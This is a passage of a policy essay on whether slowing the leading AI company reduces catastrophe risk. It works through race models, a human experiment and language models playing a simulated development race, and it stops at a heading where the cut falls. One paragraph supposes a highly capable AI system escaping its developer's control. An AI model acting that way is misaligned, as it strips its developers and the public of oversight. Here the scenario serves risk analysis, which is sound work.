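Anthropic's defence is what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". The company hopes its rivals will copy its careful practices if it shows that they are possible and good for business. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had won them over. After a few recruits do so, he says, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. CA23, who thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, agrees that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

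Anthropic's position on regulation has changed too. Amodei now proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit the pace of development. This is evidence against the claim that a careful company always works against a slowdown. Karpf could still be right that the rules would help Anthropic, but rules that help one company can also make all of them safer.

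According to Amodei, the Race to the Top works best for the company in front, but it still works "to some extent" for one that isn't. If so, Anthropic could lose first place and still keep part of its good influence, along with much of whatever bad influence its critics see. Delaying its next model by two months would not change its reputation for care, and might even gain it sympathy. Someone persuaded by this criticism should therefore worry more about the support Anthropic gets than about its speed. They might decline to work there, or stop telling other people that it is safe to work there.

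Attacking the company best known for caution could also backfire, because other developers might conclude that public safety promises only make them easier targets.

### Slowing the leader or slowing everyone

The danger of concentrated power is the only argument that clearly favours slowing the leader more than its rivals, and it applies only when the lead is large. The pace-setting argument can also favour this if its rivals depend on the leader for ideas and investment. But because three American companies are now so close together, that argument currently supports slowing the whole group.

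The wish to buy time is a reason to slow every company, because delaying one helps only until the next catches up. If the leader won't use its lead to pause, that is a reason not to protect it, but if companies fail to pause because they fear being overtaken, the remedy is again to slow them all. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that AI companies were converging on the view that a slowdown may be necessary but that none can risk stopping alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to back an international system for slowing development. People who think a careful company makes the race seem respectable have reason to withhold support from that company, and to want rules that don't depend on trusting any company.

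If one company pulled far ahead, the case for weakening the leader in particular would become stronger, but so would the case for letting a careful company keep its lead.

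## What do race models say happens when the leader's margin shrinks?

People who disagree about weakening a leader often disagree about incentives, especially whether a developer will take fewer precautions when a rival is close behind. Economists and AI researchers have studied this with *race models*, mathematical models in which rivals trade safety against the chance of finishing first. They usually look for an *equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no rival gains by changing its own choice alone. In the best-known race model, a smaller margin makes the leader less careful, and most ways of weakening the leader make a disaster more likely. Some later models give the opposite result because they make different assumptions about where the danger comes from and how rivals respond.

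### How the leader chooses its precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, while the other teams' precautions have no effect because those teams never finish.

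Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for *enmity*. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. Enmity could be high even between well-meaning companies if each trusts only itself with the technology.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities. Call the leader's margin over the runner-up ∆, and suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. The runner-up has two options:

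- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the runner-up values that outcome at 1 − *e*, so it can expect *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can cut its own precautions until it just beats the leader's score. Because it is less capable by ∆, its safety has to be slightly below *s* − ∆. It then wins, and can expect about *s* − ∆.

The runner-up does better by cutting precautions if *s* − ∆ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* > ∆/*e*. So ∆/*e* is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. Choosing less would add risk for no benefit. In equilibrium the leader therefore chooses ∆/*e*, or 1 if the margin is larger than *e*.

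When *e* is 1, the leader's safety equals its margin. The runner-up would give up every precaution to avoid losing, so the leader can adopt only as much safety as its extra capability offsets.

### What a handicap does

If *e* = 1, the leader has a capability of 0.9 and the runner-up has 0.4, the margin is 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. With a handicap of 0.3, the leader still wins, but its margin falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. A handicap of 0.5 makes the teams equal. Each can then win only by taking fewer precautions than the other, and the risk reaches 100%. A handicap of 0.9 removes all of the leader's capability and puts its rival ahead by 0.4. The risk is then 60%, which is still higher than the 50% with no handicap.

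In this model, a handicap helps only if the runner-up ends up further ahead than the leader was, so it must be more than twice the original margin. In the example, the handicap would have to exceed 1.0, but the leader has only 0.9.

In a close race, though, weakening the leader can lower the risk. If the leader has 0.9 and the runner-up 0.8, the risk starts at 90%. Handicapping the leader by 0.5 puts the runner-up ahead by 0.4 and lowers the risk to 60%. But this works only if no third team is close to the new leader. If a third team has 0.75, the new leader's margin is just 0.05 and the risk rises to 95%. The three-team case is closer to the situation in late 2026, when crippling one of the top three American companies would leave the other two almost level.

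When enmity is lower, a leader can be weakened somewhat without reducing safety. If *e* is 0.5, a margin of 0.5 is enough for complete safety, so a leader that is 0.8 ahead could lose 0.3 without becoming less careful. Someone worried about concentrated power could therefore shorten a very long lead without making the leader less safe. Once the margin falls below 0.5, though, each further loss reduces safety twice as much as it would at *e* = 1. These units can't be converted into months using the model, so it can't be used to work out how long a lead is long enough.

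### More rivals

To study the effect of the number of teams, Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ and *e* are both 1 and capabilities are publicly known, the average risk for *n* teams is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. Risk rises because the top two teams are likely to be closer together when there are more teams. The average gap between the top two is 1/(*n* + 1), and at this level of enmity the level of safety equals the gap. The researchers concluded that encouraging teams to merge would usually help. By the same reasoning, building up a new rival to the leader would usually do harm.

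Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reached a similar conclusion with a quite different model. Each company decides what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. It gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In the model, the risk of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Gan chose the settings so that the risk with three companies would match the 75% in a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the direction of the change is more informative than the percentages.

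Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that two is the most dangerous number of competitors when they value winning less than they fear a catastrophe. Polborn assumed that the least careful competitor determines the risk, whether or not it wins. With many competitors, each has only a small chance of winning, and cutting a few more precautions is less likely to change the result.

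Polborn also let competitors differ in how much they want to win. They all end up taking the same risks, at a level set by the most reckless one alone. A more careful competitor that holds back loses the prize without making the world safer, because the danger is already there. Driving the leader out of such a race would make the others more careful only if the leader was the most reckless competitor. Even then, having one fewer competitor could make the rest bolder.

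### What the teams know about each other

In the 2013 model, teams take more risks when they know more. Suppose there are two teams, *e* is 1 and µ is 3, so that capability usually matters more than cutting precautions. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose complete safety and the risk is zero. If each knows only its own, the average risk is 15%, and if each knows both, it is 30%. (With µ at 1, the three figures are 50%, 67% and 67%.)

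This is because a team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and weak teams seldom win. When capabilities are public, even a strong team takes risks if it knows a rival is close behind.

The effect of a handicap also depends on what the teams know. If *e* is 1 and each of two teams knows only its own capability, a team's safety is half its capability, up to a maximum of 1. The leader in the earlier example, with a capability of 0.9, would run a 55% risk. A secret handicap of 0.3 would raise that to 70%, and one large enough to let the runner-up win would raise it to 80%. No secret handicap can lower the risk in this version, because the most capable team always wins and a less capable winner is less careful. But lawsuits and laws are public, so rivals would see them and adjust.

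Armstrong's team also assumed that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) added luck to a race between two countries. Its *decisiveness* parameter, *m*, measures how strongly the score determines the winner. If *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss. If *m* is 6, a score advantage of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and an advantage of 0.5 gives 95%. As *m* grows without limit, the results match those of the 2013 model.

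The finding that it is dangerous for rivals to know each other's capabilities is weaker when luck matters more. When two countries learn how capable the other is, they may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut their precautions. The second effect dominates when decisiveness is high, meaning that luck matters little. As luck becomes more important, cutting precautions improves a country's odds by less, so even close rivals become much more careful. Public information is then safer than private information, and the switch comes at *m* = 6 in the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot. If AI breakthroughs depend heavily on luck, a shrinking margin should therefore be less dangerous than the 2013 model implies.

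They use the space race to illustrate what happens when a close rival's progress becomes public. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed American satellite project. The United States launched its first satellite four months later. This is good evidence that a visible rival makes a country hurry, but weaker evidence that hurrying reduces safety.

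They also considered races in which the loser's precautions matter too, for example because both sides run dangerous tests. Each side then has less reason to be careful, since the other can cause a disaster anyway. If winner and loser contribute equally to the danger, each may take only half the precautions it would take if only the winner's mattered. This seems closer to AI than the original assumption, because a company in second place still trains and uses powerful models.

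### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

In the 2013 model, each team has a fixed capability and chooses only its precautions. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead give each firm a limited budget to divide between speed and safety. Spending more on speed improves a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. In their model, spreading a fixed pool of resources over more firms shifts spending from safety to speed, which raises the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives.

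Giving every firm a bigger budget always makes AGI arrive sooner, but its effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. With few firms, a bigger budget lowers the risk because they can spend on safety as well as speed. Past a critical number of firms, it raises the risk, and achieving AGI becomes a bad bet for the firms themselves. They race anyway because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt them just as much. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, that they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

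Taking resources from firms seems like a good idea in a crowded race, where it both delays AGI and makes it safer. In a race between a few firms, it delays AGI but makes it more dangerous. Nobody knows whether today's industry has more or fewer firms than the critical number at which the effect on safety reverses.

This result doesn't directly show what happens when only the leader is weakened, because it concerns resources per firm and so describes a rise or fall in every firm's budget. It fits a tax on computing power better than a lawsuit against one company, which leaves its rivals' budgets alone and may bring them new customers. The headline findings concern the number of firms and the size of their budgets, with no separate result for a leader and a runner-up.

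*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) calculates how cheaper computing power would affect spending on safety when competitors are unequal. Subsidising a competitor that was much more safety-conscious or productive than its rivals often made the race safer, but subsidising one that was only somewhat better could often make the race more dangerous.

Jensen's team studied subsidies rather than penalties, but taking resources from a leader is roughly the opposite of subsidising it. If the effects also reverse, weakening a leader would be most harmful when it is far more careful or capable than the rest, and might help when it is only slightly ahead. This is a guess, though it is consistent with the 2013 model, in which a wide gap is better than a narrow one.

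### Releasing now or testing first

A shrinking margin might also lead a company to release a model before testing it properly. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two identical firms over two periods. Each can release its product in the first period, or test it then and release it in the second. A firm that releases a safe product before its rival keeps more than half of the market later. If a product turns out to be unsafe, its maker pays for part of the harm and withdraws it.

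Suppose a firm with the whole market earns 1 in each period from a safe product and loses 4.5 from an unsafe one, and each product has a 20% chance of being unsafe. The firm can expect to lose 0.1 by releasing a product without testing it, since 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4.5 = −0.1. If testing always reveals whether the product is safe, a firm with no rivals would test first and release only if the product passed.

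Suppose a firm has a rival, and releasing first raises the firm's later market share from 50% to 65%. This advantage matters only if both products are safe, which has a probability of 64% if their flaws are independent, so it is worth 0.64 × 0.15, or 0.096. That is slightly less than the expected loss of 0.1 from releasing first, so a firm will wait if it expects its rival to wait. But if the rival releases immediately, the two firms share the market, and the expected loss from releasing is only 0.05, so the firm releases too. Either both wait or both rush, depending on what each expects of the other. Choi and colleagues call the rush a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out".

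The danger grows if the two products have the same flaws, as they may if both firms build AI in the same way. The chance that both products are safe is then 80% and being first is worth 0.12, so neither firm will wait.

Competition can make firms delay a release as well as hurry it. If their own tests are poor and their products are similar, each firm can learn more by watching what happens to its rival's product, so each waits for the other to release first. Firms tend to release too early when the chance of an unsafe product is low, and to wait for each other when it is higher. When it is very high, neither releases in the first period, with or without competition.

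Because the two firms are identical, the model has no leader to weaken. But a company with a long lead is in much the same position as the firm with no rivals, and can take the time to test. If a handicap lets a rival release a similar product at the same time, the company begins to fear missing out. Making it easier for customers to switch suppliers reduces that fear, because it reduces the reward for being first. The model is less useful for thinking about loss of control, since it assumes that a firm can always withdraw an unsafe product.

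### When a smaller margin or a slower leader helps

Most of these models let each competitor choose only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Meanwhile, a safety threshold rises steadily as researchers learn more. Disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm passes that threshold, and it would end both firms' profits, so the leader has its own reason to slow down.

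If the danger is low enough, both firms race. If it is high, racing regardless is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader can gain by slowing down. In between, the leader's choice depends on what it expects the runner-up to do after catching up. In one example, a firm racing at full speed gains 1 unit of capability per unit of time, and the leader has just reached the threshold with a lead of 0.1 units. Racing is worth 0.345 to the leader. Slowing down is worth about 0.370 if the runner-up also slows down after catching up, but only 0.340 if it keeps racing.

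A smaller gap makes slowing down more attractive here, because the leader gives up less by letting its rival catch up. With the numbers in that example, slowing down immediately beats racing forever only if the gap is below about 0.29. Weakening a leader that was further ahead than this could make it more cautious, the opposite of the 2013 model's result. But this works only if the leader trusts its rival to stop at the threshold, and a leader that has just been attacked may not have that trust.

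Fudenberg and Koh also found that secrecy can make restraint harder. If rivals learn about a new model only when its developer deploys it, the developer can build a large lead before they respond. At moderate levels of danger, mutual restraint breaks down if rivals take too long to find out. OpenAI and Anthropic have unreleased models, so this version of the problem already exists.

Slowing one company can also help if every company's research is dangerous, whoever wins. In Gan's model, three equal companies each spend half of their computing power on capability research. If one of them cuts that to almost nothing, the other two reduce theirs to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. Both the first company's cut and its rivals' response contribute to the drop. In the 2013 model, a company's work no longer affects the risk once it loses the race.

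However, the three companies start level, so none of them loses a lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading country and a follower, and in that model slowing only the leader raises the global risk of catastrophe. One policy keeps the leader's risk below a ceiling by slowing its development and moving computing power to safety work. This lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 65% when there is no follower. If a follower keeps racing, the same policy raises the global risk from 80% to 97%, under one of the model's two assumptions about when the danger ends. Making the leader do its research with older models raises the global risk to 87%. Under both policies, the follower can catch up with the leader, and its own system becomes a much larger part of the danger.

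### Leaders that ignore their margin

The developers in these models are careful only to the extent that it benefits them. The leader in the 2013 example takes half of the possible precautions because its margin is 0.5, and it would take fewer if the margin were smaller. A smaller margin might not change a real leader's caution. The leader might be careful however close its rivals are, because of its values or legal obligations, or reckless however far ahead it is.

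Fixing the leader's safety in the 2013 model, so that only the runner-up responds, shows what difference this makes. The table uses the same capabilities as before, 0.9 and 0.4, with *e* = 1.

| Handicap | Risk if the leader adjusts to its margin | Risk if it always takes half the precautions | Risk if it never takes any |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 80% | 70% | 100% |
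| 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 60% | 10% | 60% |

If the leader always takes half the possible precautions, even a small handicap is disastrous, because the runner-up can then win, but only by dropping nearly all of its own precautions. A larger handicap lets the runner-up win while taking more precautions. A leader that insisted on complete safety would lose even without a handicap.

If the leader never takes precautions, a small handicap makes no difference because the leader still wins. Once the handicap exceeds 0.5, the risk starts to fall because the runner-up can win while taking some precautions. So the case for weakening a leader is strongest when the leader would be reckless regardless of its position, the handicap is large, and the runner-up would use its advantage to be careful. It also requires that no third developer is close behind.

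The table leaves out time, as the 2013 model does, so a handicap never delays the dangerous system. It also leaves out copying, so a slower leader never slows its rivals. Both omissions make a handicap look worse than it might be. But the model also has no third company that hires the leader's researchers, and no staff or investors who would push a struggling leader to catch up, and leaving these out makes a handicap look better than it might be.

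## Does a developer that falls behind take more risks?

Weakening a leader may leave it trailing a rival. A trailing developer might become reckless because it expects to lose if it is cautious. It might also give up, or carry on as before. Theory gives fairly clear conditions for each response, but there is little experimental evidence.

### Why a trailing player might gamble

In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner can cause a disaster. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a race in which either side can cause one. Two countries each try to be the first to deploy a risky technology, such as an AI weapon. The 2022 draft is marked as preliminary, and Fudenberg and Koh were still citing it in September 2026.

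Each country has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every round it either waits or deploys a version of the technology. If the race continues, it then moves up a level with probability α. *Full* deployment uses the most capable version the country's knowledge allows, while *partial* deployment uses a version one level lower, which the country understands better. A country at level 2 can do either, but a country at level 1 has no safer version, so it must deploy fully or wait. A country at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it without danger.

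Below level 3, an attempt can win the race, cause a disaster that hurts both countries, or fail harmlessly so that the race goes on. Full deployment causes a disaster with probability δ₀, and partial deployment does so with a smaller probability δ₁. The chance of a harmless failure is σ₁ at capability 1 and a smaller σ₂ at capability 2. If both countries deploy in the same round, the more capable version gets the first chance to end the race. If the two versions are equally capable, a coin toss decides which goes first.

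The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and each country gets −1 if there is a disaster. *e* is enmity, as in the 2013 model, but here it is always below 1, so both countries would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

A simplified case shows why a country might gamble anyway. Suppose a country at level 1 is sure to lose if it waits, so waiting is worth −*e*. If it tries once to deploy, it causes a disaster with probability δ₀, fails and loses later with probability σ₁, and otherwise wins. The attempt is worth −δ₀ − σ₁*e*, which is better than waiting if

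*e*(1 − σ₁) > δ₀.

The term 1 − σ₁, which Stafford and colleagues call "low-tech performance", is the chance that the attempt ends the race, through either victory or disaster. A trailing country gambles only if it badly wants to avoid losing and its inferior technology has a reasonable chance of working. If the technology hardly ever works, an attempt adds danger with little chance of victory, so a country that is hopelessly behind gives up.

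Suppose δ₀ is 0.11, δ₁ is 0.01 and 1 − σ₁ is 0.14. If the trailing country deploys, it has a 3% chance of winning and an 11% chance of causing a disaster. Those odds are bad, but deploying is still better than certain defeat if *e* is above about 0.79. If the country catches up to level 2, it can deploy an equally capable system that it understands better, which raises its chance of winning to 13% and lowers its chance of causing a disaster to 1%. It becomes safer because it has a better option, though it wants to win just as much as before.

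Stafford and colleagues compare competing developers to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are neck and neck have a fair chance of winning honestly, so they are unlikely to cheat if they might be caught. Those far behind give up. Runners who are slightly behind are the most tempted to cheat, because they can't win otherwise.

### When a gap is more dangerous than a tie

The paper's Proposition 2 compares a *gap*, in which one country is at level 2 and the other at level 1, with a *tie*, in which both are at level 2. Let *R*(gap) and *R*(tie) be the probability that the race eventually ends in disaster from each starting point, assuming the countries settle on the safest available equilibrium. The proposition holds if δ₁ is low enough, δ₀ is neither very high nor very low, and α is either low enough or high enough. There is then a threshold τ, somewhere between 2δ₁ and 1 − σ₂ − δ₀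 + δ₁, that separates three cases:

- If *e*(1 − σ₁) > τ, then *R*(gap) > *R*(tie) > 0. The trailing country gambles, so the risk falls if it catches up.
- If 2δ₁ < *e*(1 − σ₁) ≤ τ, then *R*(tie) > *R*(gap) > 0. The trailing country waits while it is behind and starts deploying once it catches up, so the risk rises.
- If *e*(1 − σ₁) ≤ 2δ₁, both risks are zero, because neither country deploys anything until someone reaches level 3.

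Stafford and colleagues map these regions with δ₀ = 0.11, δ₁ = 0.01, σ₂ = 0.75 and α = 0.01, while varying enmity and low-tech performance. Under their rules, with those settings and 1 − σ₁ = 0.14, the risk of disaster when *e* is 0.9 is about 41% in a gap and 7% in a tie. When *e* is 0.5, the risk is about 7% in both, and only very slightly higher in a tie. In this example, a gap adds far more risk when the trailing country is desperate than it removes when that country isn't.

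The leader may respond to a desperate rival by taking more risk, because winning quickly removes the chance that the rival will cause a disaster later. Higher enmity therefore makes both sides more dangerous, and in this model it never makes the race safer.

Better safety technology can also backfire. In one of the paper's examples, with *e* at 0.3, both countries always deploy fully if the risk of disaster from doing so is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the trailing country may wait, and above 20% the leader may wait too. A discovery that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both countries into deployments they would otherwise have avoided. This is less of a problem when enmity is high, because desperate countries may already be deploying. Anyone considering sharing safety research with a trailing developer should ask whether the research would make the developer's existing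 plans safer or encourage riskier ones.

### Should outsiders widen or narrow the gap?

Stafford and colleagues ask whether middle powers should try to change the gap between great powers. They imagine growing hostility between the United States and China, with one ahead in autonomous weapons and the other willing to take risks. Other countries might make the world safer by helping the trailing country catch up, so that it could compete without being reckless, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that its rival stopped competing.

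The researchers warn against "an overly general interpretation" of this result. Outsiders might do better to reduce the hostility by building institutions that both sides trust, or to use rewards and penalties to stop both from deploying a particularly risky technology. The researchers think the model is more useful for recognising dangerous moments than for deciding whom to help.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models another possible remedy, a pact in which the trailing country gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can last without outside enforcement because each side may do better by keeping it than by breaking it. But when the rewards for being ahead are large, it works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too large nor too small.

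In both papers, outsiders or the leader give the trailing country something. Holding the leader back would also narrow the gap, but it wouldn't have the same effect, because the trailing country becomes safer by gaining knowledge itself. In the example with *e* at 0.9, suppose someone could push the leader down to level 1. The two countries would then be equal, and both could wait. But as soon as one advanced, the other would be behind again and ready to gamble. The overall risk would still be about 41%, although any disaster would probably come later.

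The model is therefore a stronger argument for teaching a desperate runner-up than for weakening the leader. But teaching the runner-up shortens the lead that a careful leader might have used to pause.

### Whether a developer in second place can cause the disaster

All of this assumes that a developer can cause a catastrophe while it is behind. Other models assume it can't. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, assumes that only the most capable firm's progress adds danger, so a trailing firm can race to catch up with a paused leader without adding any. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, by contrast, a follower that starts six months behind is itself a danger.

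For loss of control, the danger from a careless trailing developer probably depends on how far behind it is. An AI system has to be very capable before it can escape its developer, and the leader will normally build such a system first. Until the trailing developer reaches that level too, its carelessness can do only limited damage. But the top American companies are within weeks of each other, so a trailing company could have a dangerous system soon after the leader does. That makes its recklessness a much greater concern than if it were two years behind.

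A trailing developer could also add to the danger before it builds anything dangerous, by changing what its rivals expect. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that would each prefer to stop if the other did. Each firm suspects that its rival may never stop, and learns only after a delay if it has. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is moderate, the firms might either stop at once or race until disaster. Two sensible firms become unlikely to race forever only if trust is high. If a company that has just lost its lead looks desperate, the new leader may conclude that stopping is pointless.

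### An experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They paired participants online and asked each to run an imaginary company. In every round, each player chose a Safe move, which took them forward one step, or an Unsafe move, which took them forward one and a half. Unsafe moves also earned more immediately. If the rival played Safe, an Unsafe move earned 2.4 units and a Safe move earned 1. If the rival played Unsafe, an Unsafe move earned 2 and a Safe move earned 0.6.

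The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the fraction of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers always kept their earnings.

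The results didn't support either of the researchers' main preregistered predictions. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. From the second round onwards, 56.4% of moves were Unsafe in the 90% group and 55.8% in the 60% group, compared with 64.0% in a 10% group that the researchers added later. A gambling task that measured players' appetite for risk also didn't predict how they played.

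The finding in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Researchers choose this kind of analysis after seeing some of the results, which makes it more likely to turn up chance patterns. The table gives coefficients from three versions of the analysis. A positive coefficient means a player was more likely to choose Unsafe.

| | Simple version | Effects can depend on the last moves | Same, also counting the player's opening move |
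|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's last move was Unsafe | 0.863 (*p* < 0.001) | 0.640 (*p* = 0.001) | 0.607 (*p* = 0.002) |
| Each step ahead | 0.106 (not significant) | −0.238 (*p* = 0.113) | −0.296 (*p* = 0.048) |
| Extra effect of each step ahead if the player's own last move was Unsafe | not included | 0.448 (*p* = 0.016) | 0.466 (*p* = 0.011) |

In the second and third versions, the figures for each step ahead apply when both players have just moved Safe. Being ahead made players significantly more careful only in the third version, where the effect was barely significant and each extra step reduced the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter. If the player had just moved Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimate became positive (−0.296 + 0.466 = 0.170), so players who were further ahead were if anything *more* likely to choose Unsafe. The simple version points the same way. The claim that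 falling behind drives unsafe development is much stronger than these numbers support.

The rival's last move was a better predictor. In the third version, a player who had just moved Safe had 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if the rival had just moved Unsafe rather than Safe. But in another planned analysis, which allowed some pairs to be riskier than others throughout the race, the coefficient for the rival's last move was only 0.282 and no longer significant at the usual 5% level (*p* = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs.

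The experiment could also have missed a real effect of falling behind. Nobody assigned players to first or second place. Unsafe moves are faster, so people who like making them tend to get ahead, and leaders therefore take more risks than being ahead alone would cause. A better test would put players ahead or behind at random and compare how often each group then made unsafe moves.

### Language models in the same game

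In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe moves ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people.

The models also responded to different information. The researchers trained a separate program to predict each group's next moves and measured how much it relied on each piece of information. For people, the rival's last move accounted for 48% of that reliance and the gap between the players for 14%. The figures were 4% and 44% for GPT-5-nano, and 51% and 4% for Claude Sonnet 5.

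In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33% when it was last. This fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. But when the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker, the model chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about equally often in every position. Across the models tested with these descriptions, changing the executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, a far larger effect than that of position in the race.

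It isn't clear that the models understood the game. The team gave a detailed comprehension test to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that wasn't among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how a company would behave, even one that let AI make many of its decisions.

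### How far the experiments apply to companies

The obvious problem with the experiment is its small prize. People may behave very differently when billions of dollars and their life's work are at stake. Companies also have boards, lawyers and regulators who can restrain them or push them to hurry. Players had only one rival and could not talk to it.

A more serious problem is that only the winner of the game can suffer a setback, whereas coming second would not protect a developer from an AI catastrophe. A trailing player risks nothing by moving Unsafe unless it catches up, and sometimes it is better off losing. For example, if the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always moves Unsafe, a player who does the same will tie and can expect to keep about 7 units after allowing for a setback. A player who opens with a Safe move and then copies the rival will lose by half a step but keep about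 17 units.

Fernández Domingos and Han review earlier experiments on contests, which give some independent support to the idea that losing encourages risk. People often took more risks when they had little chance of winning or when the winner took most of the prize, though the results depended on the details of the contest. Companies could well behave the same way, but these experiments don't show how strong the effect would be. The past behavior of AI companies that were behind is better evidence.

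### A leader pushed into second place

A company that has just lost its lead probably still has a chance of regaining it. It still has most of its researchers and chips, and its models are almost as good as the new leader's. In the Stafford model's terms, its low-tech performance is high, so whether it gambles depends mainly on how much it minds losing.

Coming second in a market is usually much less painful than losing a war, because a company can still make a great deal of money in second place. Enmity may therefore be lower between companies than between hostile countries. But it could be high for a company that has borrowed heavily on the promise of leading, or one whose executives expect the winner to gain lasting power over everyone else.

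A developer known for caution may still take more risks if it falls behind. If it fears catastrophe above all, it should much prefer a rival's safe victory to a disaster, so it has little reason to take more risks. But if it trusts only itself with the technology, the belief that made it careful while it was ahead could drive it to take risks to catch up. Anthropic is the obvious company to worry about if Zarkesh's account of its thinking is right.

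How much risk a trailing developer takes also depends on how much time it has to catch up. In the settings Stafford and colleagues used for their map, a trailing country has only a 1% chance of moving up a level each round, so it will probably lose before it does. AI companies, by contrast, have recently regained first place within weeks. A company that expects to do so again has little reason to take more risks, and a short setback today might hardly change its behaviour. The same setback would be more dangerous if everyone believed the next model would decide the race.

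If three companies were nearly equal, weakening one would leave two tied for the lead and one behind. In a three-player version of their model, Stafford and colleagues found that this arrangement could be safer than either a three-way tie or a race with a single leader when enmity and low-tech performance were at intermediate levels. When both were high, the three-way tie was safest. Weakening one of the three could therefore reduce the danger if that company would accept second place for a while, and increase it if the company was desperate.

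The risk also depends on the size of the setback. A company may be able to recover from a small one by ordinary means, and it may stop competing after a very large one. The greatest danger comes from a setback in between, after which the company has lost its lead and can no longer win safely, but could still win by cutting corners on safety. Outsiders have little hope of deliberately avoiding a setback of that size, because they can't measure the company's lead or control the delay precisely enough.

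## How much can outsiders know about the caution of the leader and the runner-up?

Anyone who wants to weaken a leader has to judge the caution of at least two developers, and the difference between them matters more than how cautious either one is.

Evidence of caution is strongest when a reckless company would struggle to produce it. Statements are the weakest evidence, since any chief executive can call for restraint. A written policy is somewhat better because employees and journalists can check whether the company follows it, although the company can rewrite it. Delaying a model or giving up a contract costs money, and a company indifferent to safety has little reason to accept the loss. Inspection by outsiders is the hardest evidence to fake, provided the inspectors can see the company's models and internal records and the company can't decide what they publish.

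The three leading American companies have all made the right statements about pausing AI development, but a reckless company could have made them too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI, within days of each other, endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Google DeepMind's chief executive has also said he would support a pause. Every offer applied only if companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify, and no company offered to go first.

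An embarrassing admission is better evidence. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its own rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an 11-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse that it had previously missed, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's report. The disclosure is evidence for Anthropic's honesty and against its competence, but both are different from caution.

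### The promise Anthropic withdrew

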